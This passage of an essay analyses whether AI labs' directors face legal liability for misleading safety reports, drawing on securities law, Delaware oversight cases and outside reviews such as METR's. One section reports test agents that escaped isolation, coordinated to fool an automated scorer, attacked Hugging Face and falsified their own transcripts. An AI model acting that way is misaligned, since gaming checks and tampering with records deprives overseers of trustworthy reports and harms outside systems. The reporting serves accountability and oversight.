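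OpenAI had not gone public by early December 2026. Its directors will face liability under section 11 only if it registers shares for sale, and submitting a confidential draft to the SEC does not create that liability.

### One sentence, three directors

Suppose a lab writes in its registration statement that it tested its newest model and found that the model fell below the lab's danger threshold for biological weapons. The testers had run only 60 of their 100 planned tests when the launch date arrived. Their full report mentions this, but management's one-page summary does not. The claim in the registration statement is literally true but misleading, because investors would assume the lab had finished testing. After the offering, a newspaper reveals that the testing was incomplete, and the shares fall.

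Reed, an outside director, read the summary and believed it. Section 141(e) would probably protect him in a Delaware suit, but he would probably lose under section 11 because no expert had certified the sentence and he had not investigated it. He could argue that he reasonably relied on the head of safety, whose job was to know the facts. But the statement was important, and he could have found the problem by asking for the report.

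Quinn met the testers without the chief executive present. She asked which version of the model they had tested, whether they had finished and whether anyone disagreed with the result. She then compared the sentence with their full report, found the gap and had the lab disclose it. If the lab had refused, she could have resigned and disclaimed the sentence. If the testers had lied to her and falsified the report, she would have had a good defence, because she had checked what she could easily verify.

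Cole hired an outside firm to examine the testers' records and repeat some of the tests. He would have the strongest proof of a reasonable investigation, provided the firm saw the original records. A review of management's summary alone would add little to that proof. If the firm warned him about the missing tests and he approved the sentence anyway, he would have no defence, and the firm's report would be the investors' best evidence against him.

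Section 11 therefore gives Reed a strong reason to question the testers, as Quinn does, but gives Quinn a weaker reason to have someone else look at the results, as Cole does. *BarChris* required directors to check management's claims, and questioning the testers is one way to do that. Cole's approach becomes more valuable when the testers are unreliable, for instance because they own shares that the offering will let them sell. A court might then decide that a prudent person would want someone else to look at the results, though no court appears to have ruled on this for AI testing.

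### Naming the evaluator as an expert

If the outside firm certified the test result and consented to being named, the easier standard would apply to that part of the registration statement. Reed would probably win, since he had no reason to doubt the firm. Quinn would lose if she had learned about the missing tests and said nothing, as *WorldCom* implies. So naming an expert would give investors an independent check but reduce what the directors had to check themselves.

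The evaluator might not count as an expert under Section 11, which refers to accountants, engineers, appraisers and others whose profession gives authority to what they say. AI evaluators don't have the licences and detailed auditing standards that accountants have, so a court would have to decide whether AI evaluation is such a profession.

Evaluators would also have good reasons to refuse. A named expert is liable to investors for the part it certifies, unless it can prove that it investigated reasonably. In an offering the size of Anthropic's, claims could reach billions of dollars, far more than a small firm or a nonprofit could pay. Evaluators also depend on the lab for access to the model and its records. And somebody may later find a better way to draw out a dangerous ability, which would make an evaluator's result look wrong even if it had tested competently.

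Credit rating agencies faced the same choice in July 2010, when Congress removed their exemption from liability as experts. They refused to let issuers of asset-backed bonds include their ratings in registration statements. Within days, the SEC's staff let issuers leave the ratings out so that sales could continue. AI evaluators would probably refuse too, unless a statute capped their liability or insurers agreed to cover it.

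Under SEC staff guidance, a lab does not need an outside tester's consent if it presents the result as its own and says only that it considered outside tests. Directors would then have to meet the stricter standard, but they could use the outside tests as evidence that they had investigated.

### What section 11 leaves out

Labs often express safety claims as opinions. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, includes the conclusion "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. If a lab told investors it believed a model was safe without mentioning that its own evaluators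 disagreed, people who bought shares might have a claim. Directors therefore need to ask what an opinion is based on, even when they cannot judge whether it is right.

Congress gave companies special protection for forecasts but excluded initial public offerings from it. Even in those offerings, investors have to show more than that a forecast failed. Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold rests on expectations, and Zinner notes that the company did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. Leaving out such details gives a court less to find false.

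Companies also protect themselves by warning investors of risks. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the company's risk warnings ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Such warnings make it hard for investors to claim that the danger was not disclosed. But a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed such a claim to proceed against Alphabet over a flaw that had exposed users' data. Anthropic's November admission that it had already missed an acceleration reduced its risk of facing a similar claim.

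Investors must also have lost money, and section 11 measures that loss from no higher than the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50. Someone who bought at that price and sold at $90 would have lost $21.50 a share but could recover nothing, because $90 is above the offering price. If the shares fell to $60 because of a misstatement, buyers could recover up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion across the offering. Directors can reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall. Outside directors who did not know about the falsehood pay damages only in proportion to their share of the blame.

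To sue under section 11, buyers must show that their shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). That becomes difficult once employees and early investors sell unregistered shares on the same exchange. People who bought in Anthropic's simultaneous private placement cannot use section 11. Nobody can sue under it more than three years after the offering, so Anthropic's buyers could not use it if a hidden danger came to light in 2030.

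Section 11 requires only that a lab be honest about safety, so a lab that admitted it had barely tested a model could sell shares without breaching the section.

### False statements after the offering

Once a company is public, investors can challenge its later statements under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They must prove that the defendant meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth, though recklessness is not enough for a Delaware oversight claim.

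| Claim | What the court examines | What makes a director liable | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | The registration statement | A failure to take reasonable care | The director must disprove it |
| Exchange Act fraud | Later public statements | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | The investor |
| Delaware oversight | How the board supervised the company | Bad faith | The shareholder |

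Boeing's directors and officers have faced both of the last two claims over the same accident. Investors sued them in federal court, alleging that Boeing had made misleading statements about its commitment to safety before the door plug blew out in 2024. The federal judge let the suit proceed. In the Delaware case, the shareholders argued that this ruling pointed to bad faith. Yim and colleagues explain that Zurn disagreed because the federal court was examining Boeing's disclosures about its oversight, whereas she was examining "the oversight itself". The federal judge had also not explained which allegations were persuasive.

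On 4 August 2026, an appeals court reversed the ruling that had let investors in the federal suit sue as a class, because they had no reliable way to calculate the whole group's losses. The suit was still pending when Yim and colleagues wrote about it. A lab's investors could have the same difficulty, since they would have to separate the effect of a false safety claim from everything else that moves an AI company's share price.

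Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary, but anything it tells investors about following the policy can lead to a fraud claim. Even so, its directors had more legal reason to question the safety team before 18 November than they will have before the next model's release. That would change if Anthropic registered another sale of shares, because section 11 would then apply to the new registration statement and any annual reports incorporated into it.

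## What outside reviews of labs' safety reports have found

A lab's directors seldom have a legal duty to get management's safety reports checked, but outsiders have examined several of them. The outsiders' findings are the best public evidence of how reliable the reports are.

### Who chooses, pays and censors the reviewers

A board can get a second opinion in several ways, and management keeps more control over some of them than others.

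| Type of check | Who chooses the reviewers | Who pays | Who can cut the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board, if the auditors really report to it | The lab | Nobody, before the board reads them |
| Outside evaluators | Usually management | The lab, or the evaluator's donors | Usually the lab, to protect confidential information |
| Review of compliance with the lab's framework | Management, within any limits the law sets | The lab | Depends on the contract or statute |
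| Advisers to a board committee | The committee | The lab | The committee, before anything becomes public |

Listed companies normally have internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, credit the researcher Jonas Schuett with being among the first to argue that such auditors could check how a lab handles AI risk. In their design, a chief auditor proposes what to examine and the board approves the plan. The lab can use its own staff, an outside firm, or an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists.

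If management tells the board that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, auditors could try to get past the filter, check that it runs on every product, or find out who may switch it off and whether the board would hear about it. Gomez and colleagues think that testing the model gives the most direct evidence but costs the most and goes out of date fastest. Checking who makes decisions is cheaper, and the results last longer. Labs release a major model roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after about three releases.

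In-house auditors can see secrets that a lab would hesitate to show an outside firm, but they are harder to keep independent. Schuett saw this as a particular difficulty in fast-moving companies still run by their founders. An auditor whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive would have much the same conflict of interest as the staff who wrote the safety report.

Outside evaluators test models or study a lab's evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the company's evaluators as SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR takes no fee for its assessments but accepts free use of the models, which was worth about $400,000 in one investigation at OpenAI.

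A compliance review checks whether the lab kept its promises. Anthropic's yearly outside review does this, and the Illinois audits will too from 2028. A committee that hires its own law firm or technical experts has the most control over the questions they ask, although it still depends on employees for the answers.

### What the labs have promised

A compliance review can identify a broken commitment only if the commitment was clear enough to check. Stelling and colleagues scored each of their twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

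The gap between the best practices already in use and the median company's practices was widest in governance, which covers board oversight and internal audit. A company that followed those best practices would have scored 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Labs could probably close much of this gap quickly, because other industries have long experience with audit teams and risk committees. Nobody has comparable experience measuring whether an AI system might deceive its developers.

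Many of the commitments used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An auditor would struggle to show that a lab had broken such a framework, so a board would learn little from a clean compliance report.

### How much METR could see at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, with very different amounts of access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. An executive could truthfully tell the board that an outside evaluator had assessed the model, even though most of the evidence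 came from Anthropic.

The following month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. The reviewers read only the internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but did neither.

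Anthropic gave METR much more information for an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

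In mid-October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. These terms improve on the earlier ones, but management invited METR in, and nothing in the arrangement makes METR answerable to the directors.

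METR's verdicts have varied, which suggests it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic sends. In March 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. In May METR (2026) was much more critical of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, and thought the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and pointed to earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

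A director with no technical training could have raised some of those objections by asking how many people answered and what the company asked them.

### The August estimate of AI's effect on research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

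The main public evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding models from other labs lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

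The estimate mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

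Anthropic's policy entitles its directors to the risk report itself, so they should have seen the franker wording. The public saw only a denial that was literally consistent with the central estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

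Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), concluding from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic made its own announcement four days later, but METR's work may not have prompted it, since the company had already warned investors on 2 November.

METR's experience also shows how hard it would have been for directors to settle the question themselves. Employees told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the computers to run them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted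 a far smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions, say when Anthropic had removed something, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

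Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. His job includes approving the risk reports that METR was reviewing. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Directors need not accept the same redactions as the public, because the evidence is withheld to keep it from competitors and directors already owe the company a duty of confidentiality. A board could use METR's table as a list of what to ask for. If executives refused to show directors evidence they had already shown an outside nonprofit, the refusal would itself be a reason for concern.

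Redaction is a smaller problem for outside reviews than a lab's choice of which documents to disclose, because an evaluator cannot report that a document is missing if the lab never mentioned it. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for a pilot review in October 2025, described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

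### Eleven months without a filter

In the August risk report, Anthropic also admitted a lapse in the filters it uses to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on chats involving contractors from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

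A director who asked in January whether the filters worked might have received an accurate figure for how often they blocked dangerous requests. That figure would have left out the contractor chats, which no filter was checking and which had reached 133 million by the time the gap closed in April. More tests of the model would not have revealed the gap, but an auditor who compared a list of the company's products with the filter's logs probably would have found it.

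Anthropic itself disclosed the lapse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, but his favourable view depended on presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Anthropic's report also raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which is further evidence that the people who wrote it could deliver unwelcome news.

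### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of data as proof. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

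OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July some of them discovered they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of fooling the automatic scorer. By 11 July about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

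Some agents also researched how to falsify their own records. They found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small-scale tampering of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Incident reports usually depend on such records, so a board that receives one needs to know whether anyone checked the transcripts against logs the agents could not alter.

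Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They read more than 1,000 transcripts, but the transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

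The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They admitted that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions. Critics replied that investigators of a serious incident need the same access and editorial freedom as US transport accident investigators, and that the law should require labs to grant both if they won't do so voluntarily.

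METR investigated the agents and did not cover the people responsible for them, OpenAI's own investigation, or its planned repairs. The best public evidence of what staff knew is therefore Not For Private Gain's account of the warning signs in June and early July. That account does not establish whether the safety committee heard about these signs, so nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether the directors had a warning before the attack.

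OpenAI responded on 18 August by announcing a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. The 11-day halt in September followed after an agent reached an outside chatbot. Anthropic also slowed some of its training that summer, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents.

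The pauses would help OpenAI's directors show that the company took the danger seriously, but executives can order a pause without the board. A shareholder would want to see what the directors received before each pause and restart.

### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023 doubted the information he gave them. One of them, Helen Toner, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not tell how well those processes were working. She added that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

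Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two incidents from around the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned about the test from an employee in a hallway as they left a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

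OpenAI disputes that safety was behind the dismissal. After Altman's return, a committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited that conclusion in his reply to Toner and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

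Both accounts could be true. Directors might stop trusting a chief executive because he gave them wrong answers about safety procedures, without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

OpenAI's old board also got most of its evidence from insiders. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and the company's chief scientist, testified in a 2025 deposition that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. Most of its screenshots had come from another executive, Mira Murati. An internal auditor who answered to the board could have collected the approval records directly, which would have given the directors firmer grounds for any decision.

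### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that month that the researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

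Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A lab can legitimately dismiss someone who leaks trade secrets to an evaluator, but a lab that wanted to hide bad news might also describe a candid conversation as a leak.

The dispute matters to a board whoever is right, because METR's investigations depended on employees who answered questions and found data. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, later safety reports could become more reassuring without the models becoming safer. To resolve the dispute, directors would need someone other than the executives who decided on the dismissal to compare what the researchers told METR with what the company's rules allowed.

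### Which findings would count as red flags

On what is now public, few of these findings come close to supporting a red-flag claim.

| Finding | Did directors know? | How clear was it? | Was a law at stake? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research speed-up was near the threshold | Probably, from the private report | Clear that it was close, unclear whether it had crossed | Perhaps the ban on misleading safety statements | Announced in November that it had met the threshold |
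| Anthropic's filters were off for contractor chats | Not publicly known | Very clear once someone noticed | Possibly, if its framework had promised the filters | Disclosed the gap in August |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Not publicly known for the early signs | Early signs ambiguous, the attack itself unmistakable | California alleges inadequate safeguards | Invited investigators and paused some training twice |
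| OpenAI's board heard that all three GPT-4 features had approval | Yes, after Toner asked | Clear, if Hagey's account is right | No AI safety statute applied | The board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days |
| OpenAI dismissed three researchers | Yes, once it was public | Disputed | Possibly employment or whistleblower law | Defended the decision |

The missing filters are the one of these problems that could most easily have become a red flag. Suppose a director had learned about them in February 2026 and agreed to leave them off until a busy period ended. The lab could have fixed the problem at once, just as Regions Bank could have stopped charging its fees. If the lab had published a promise to use the filters, the delay might also have breached SB 53. Nothing public suggests that any director knew of the problem and agreed to such a delay.

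The August estimate is a much weaker basis for a lawsuit. Directors who read the private version knew that the company was uncertain, and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time. A shareholder would struggle to show that the choice between "roughly two" and "less than two" caused any harm.

Whatever OpenAI's directors knew in June, they now know that agents can escape a test, coordinate and tamper with records. A similar attack next year would be harder for them to answer for, because a court would want to know what the board had done about such a specific warning.

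### False, incomplete and uncertain reports

If Hagey's account is right, the statement to the board that all three features had approval was false, and it is the only false report among these cases. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning and wording but did not accuse it of inventing data.

Incomplete information was more common. Executives did not mention the India test to the board, and Anthropic's public estimate did not include the doubts stated in the private one. Directors are unlikely to ask about something they have never heard of, so independent verification helps most with such gaps. Verification need not involve difficult science, as when Toner exposed the GPT-4 problem by asking for the approvals.

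Outside reviewers can do less when a lab is honestly uncertain. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still thought the true rate might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Cotra warns that plans to verify and audit labs may be premature, because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model that scores well on a safety test may just have learned to pass the test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

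A board that asked for a firm answer to a question on which experts disagree would probably get false confidence. It could instead ask for the range of estimates, why the experts disagree, and what result would change their minds. An evaluator who had seen the same data as management could then say whether management had described the uncertainty fairly, as METR did with the August report.

These findings cannot show how often safety reports mislead boards, because the cases are not a random sample. Most of the evidence comes from two labs, and METR could investigate them only because they gave it access. A lab with something to hide would be less likely to do that, which would make the average report worse than the ones METR saw. But the known cases may also make labs look worse than they are, because the OpenAI investigation followed a major failure and disputes attract more attention than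 accurate, unchallenged reports. METR has also worked on pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but there is no comparable public investigation of what those companies' directors were told.

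## Whether lawsuits over oversight reward checking or record-keeping

Directors could have found some of the gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports by asking for the underlying records. Whether the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to ask depends on how courts handle such lawsuits. In Delaware, judges decide most oversight cases from company documents, before anyone testifies.

### From the disaster to the complaint

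If a lab pays $500 million to settle claims over a cyberattack that criminals carried out with its model, its directors should expect a lawsuit. Shapira (2024) observes in *Special Litigation Committees in Caremark Cases* that virtually every corporate fiasco now leads to one.

The shareholder's lawyers usually begin with a books-and-records request under section 220 of the Delaware Code. They send the lab a written demand under oath that gives a proper purpose and describes the documents they want. If the lab refuses, or does not reply within five business days, they can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder can show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. Mondaq's *Stockholders’ Increased Use of Delaware Books and Records Demands* describes this test as a low bar. Press coverage can help meet it. In March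 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for a shareholder who had asked for Paramount's records after newspapers reported that the media company's controlling shareholder was looking for a buyer, according to Prickett Jones (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholder who made the request.

These documents are usually the only internal evidence the shareholder has when a judge decides whether to dismiss the suit. In the Boeing case over the door plug, the shareholders also wanted documents that Boeing had already handed over in a federal lawsuit. Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025) reports that Zurn refused, partly because the shareholders already had the results of their section 220 request. Courts routinely dismissed oversight suits before June 2019. Shapira's *A New Caremark Era* attributes this to a rule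 that made shareholders show what directors knew without giving them any power to demand evidence. Ryan Philp of the law firm Hogan Lovells told Legal Dive that thorough use of records requests has helped more suits survive since then.

### What shareholders can see since 2025

In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the range of company documents that shareholders can inspect. The most useful documents still available for a suit over safety are minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials that directors received "in connection with actions taken". To get most other records, a shareholder has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary and essential. The company can also black out anything unrelated to the shareholder's purpose.

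The words "actions taken" could matter a great deal at a lab. If directors vote on a release, the safety report behind the vote is on the list. But at Anthropic, executives normally approve a risk report and then send it to the board. The company could argue that directors who read the report and did nothing took no action, so shareholders cannot see it. A shareholder could reply that a decision not to intervene is an "action", a word the statute does not define.

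A company with brief minutes is also in a better position than one with none. If a company has no minutes of its board meetings, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent", which might include directors' emails, but this exception does not obviously apply when minutes exist and reveal little. Before 2025, access to emails could depend on how thorough the formal records were, so a company with sparse minutes was more likely to have to produce emails than it is now.

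Much of the evidence against Boeing's board in 2021 came from outside its formal papers. Under the current rules, shareholders might not have obtained Muilenburg's reassuring emails, Collins's proposal for a meeting about quality, or the factory manager's warning. They would have had a better chance of getting emails about the call on 23 November 2018, because nobody took minutes of it.

Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* explains that the limits also apply to events before the legislation passed, except in proceedings under way by 17 February 2025. The Paramount dispute was in court by then, so the shareholder's victory provides little evidence of how judges will apply the new list.

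On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld another part of the same legislation, the new protections for deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. The court did not address the inspection limits, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144*. The limits remain in force, but *Rutledge* does not settle whether they are constitutional.

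Directors have much broader access than shareholders. Under the same section, any director may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the job, and the company must prove that the purpose is improper. A lab director who doubts a safety report can therefore demand the test logs and go to court if executives refuse. The section does not require directors to use this right.

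### Getting past the board

A shareholder who has not asked the board to sue must next show that asking would be futile. For each claim, the court asks whether each director gained personally from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained or faces such liability. The shareholder can proceed if at least half the directors meet any of these conditions, which means four on a lab's board of eight. Courts normally look at the board in office when the shareholder sued, so directors who joined after the disaster but before the suit make futility harder to show.

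In an oversight suit, the likelihood of liability usually decides the matter, and the shareholder has to support it with specific facts suggesting bad faith. Zurn wrote in 2026 that her analysis of the Boeing suit "begins and ends" with futility. She did not rule on whether the board had supervised the factory well.

A suit that passes this test can still end early. The board may appoint a special litigation committee of independent directors, who investigate the claims and can ask the court to dismiss the suit. If the suit continues, the shareholder's lawyers can then demand internal emails and question directors under oath, which gives the directors a strong reason to settle.

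### Who ends up paying

The suit against the directors of Meta, Facebook's parent company, got further in court than most oversight suits. It began in 2018, after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data about millions of Facebook users. Shareholders alleged that the board had repeatedly failed to stop privacy violations, for which the company paid a $5 billion fine to the Federal Trade Commission. The fine may have been crucial to the 2023 ruling that let the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial Over Cambridge Analytica Scandal Tests Chancery Court*.

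The Meta trial opened on 16 July 2025, seven months before Blue Bell's, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) describes it as the first trial of a Caremark claim. The parties settled on the second day, before Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to testify. The defendants agreed to a $190 million payment, and the board agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The payment was less than 3% of the $8 billion the shareholders had once sought.

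The $190 million settlement by Meta's directors goes to the company, not to individual investors (Claims Journal, *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million*, 2025). The money comes from directors' liability insurance (Outlook Business, *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*). Insurers also funded the $237.5 million settlement of the first Boeing suit.

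Delaware lets a company pay its directors' legal costs in a derivative suit. On the usual reading, it doesn't let the company pay the settlement, since the company would be paying itself, but the company can buy insurance that covers it. These policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but only once a final judgment has established it. Directors therefore stay insured if they settle, but might have to pay personally if they lose at trial for bad faith. The shareholder's lawyers also have reason to settle, because a victory could leave them trying to collect hundreds of millions of dollars from individuals.

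An oversight suit is most likely to burden a lab's directors with years of litigation, damaging publicity and the prospect of testifying. They can avoid most of that if the judge dismisses the case at the start, when the evidence consists mainly of the board's own records.

### What minutes can prove

Because Boeing had handed over hundreds of thousands of pages before the 2021 ruling, Zurn inferred that if the documents didn't show the directors doing something that would have helped their defence, it hadn't happened. A lab's board that questions the head of evaluations for an hour, but records only that "a discussion followed", could therefore look in court like a board that asked nothing.

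In 2026 the records helped the directors. The shareholders' complaint quoted many reports of problems, and the defence gave the court the documents in at least 150 exhibits. Zurn could therefore check whether the complaint described them accurately or left out what management was doing about each problem. The 2025 legislation supports this tactic by letting a company make inspection conditional on everything it hands over counting as part of any later complaint.

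Law firms have drawn practical advice from the ruling. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) tells boards to "create a contemporaneous record demonstrating that the board actively engaged with reported risks". It adds that Boeing benefited from recording each risk along with "the diagnosis, owner and response". A year earlier, according to Today's General Counsel, the law firm Cooley recommended "comprehensive and accurate records", which might spare a company from having to produce emails or texts. Duane Morris' *Section 220* says companies too often treat minutes as "an afterthought". Larkin, Bookout and Bannon's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* focuses more on substance, suggesting that directors review whether their monitoring provides "meaningful oversight". But neither this article nor Debevoise's advises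 boards to have outsiders test management's figures.

Good minutes can help a board oversee management as well as defend itself in court. For the lab whose system for monitoring AI agents misses a tenth of what they do, an entry that "management updated the board on monitoring" is of little use. A better one would record that a director asked how staff had measured the gap, that the head of infrastructure promised to close it by 30 June, and that the board would see new figures in July. That entry would be evidence of good faith in court, and it would also remind the directors in July to ask whether the gap had closed.

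Even an excellent entry in the minutes cannot show that the original figure was right. If staff measured the gap badly and the true figure was a third, the minutes would accurately record the wrong figure.

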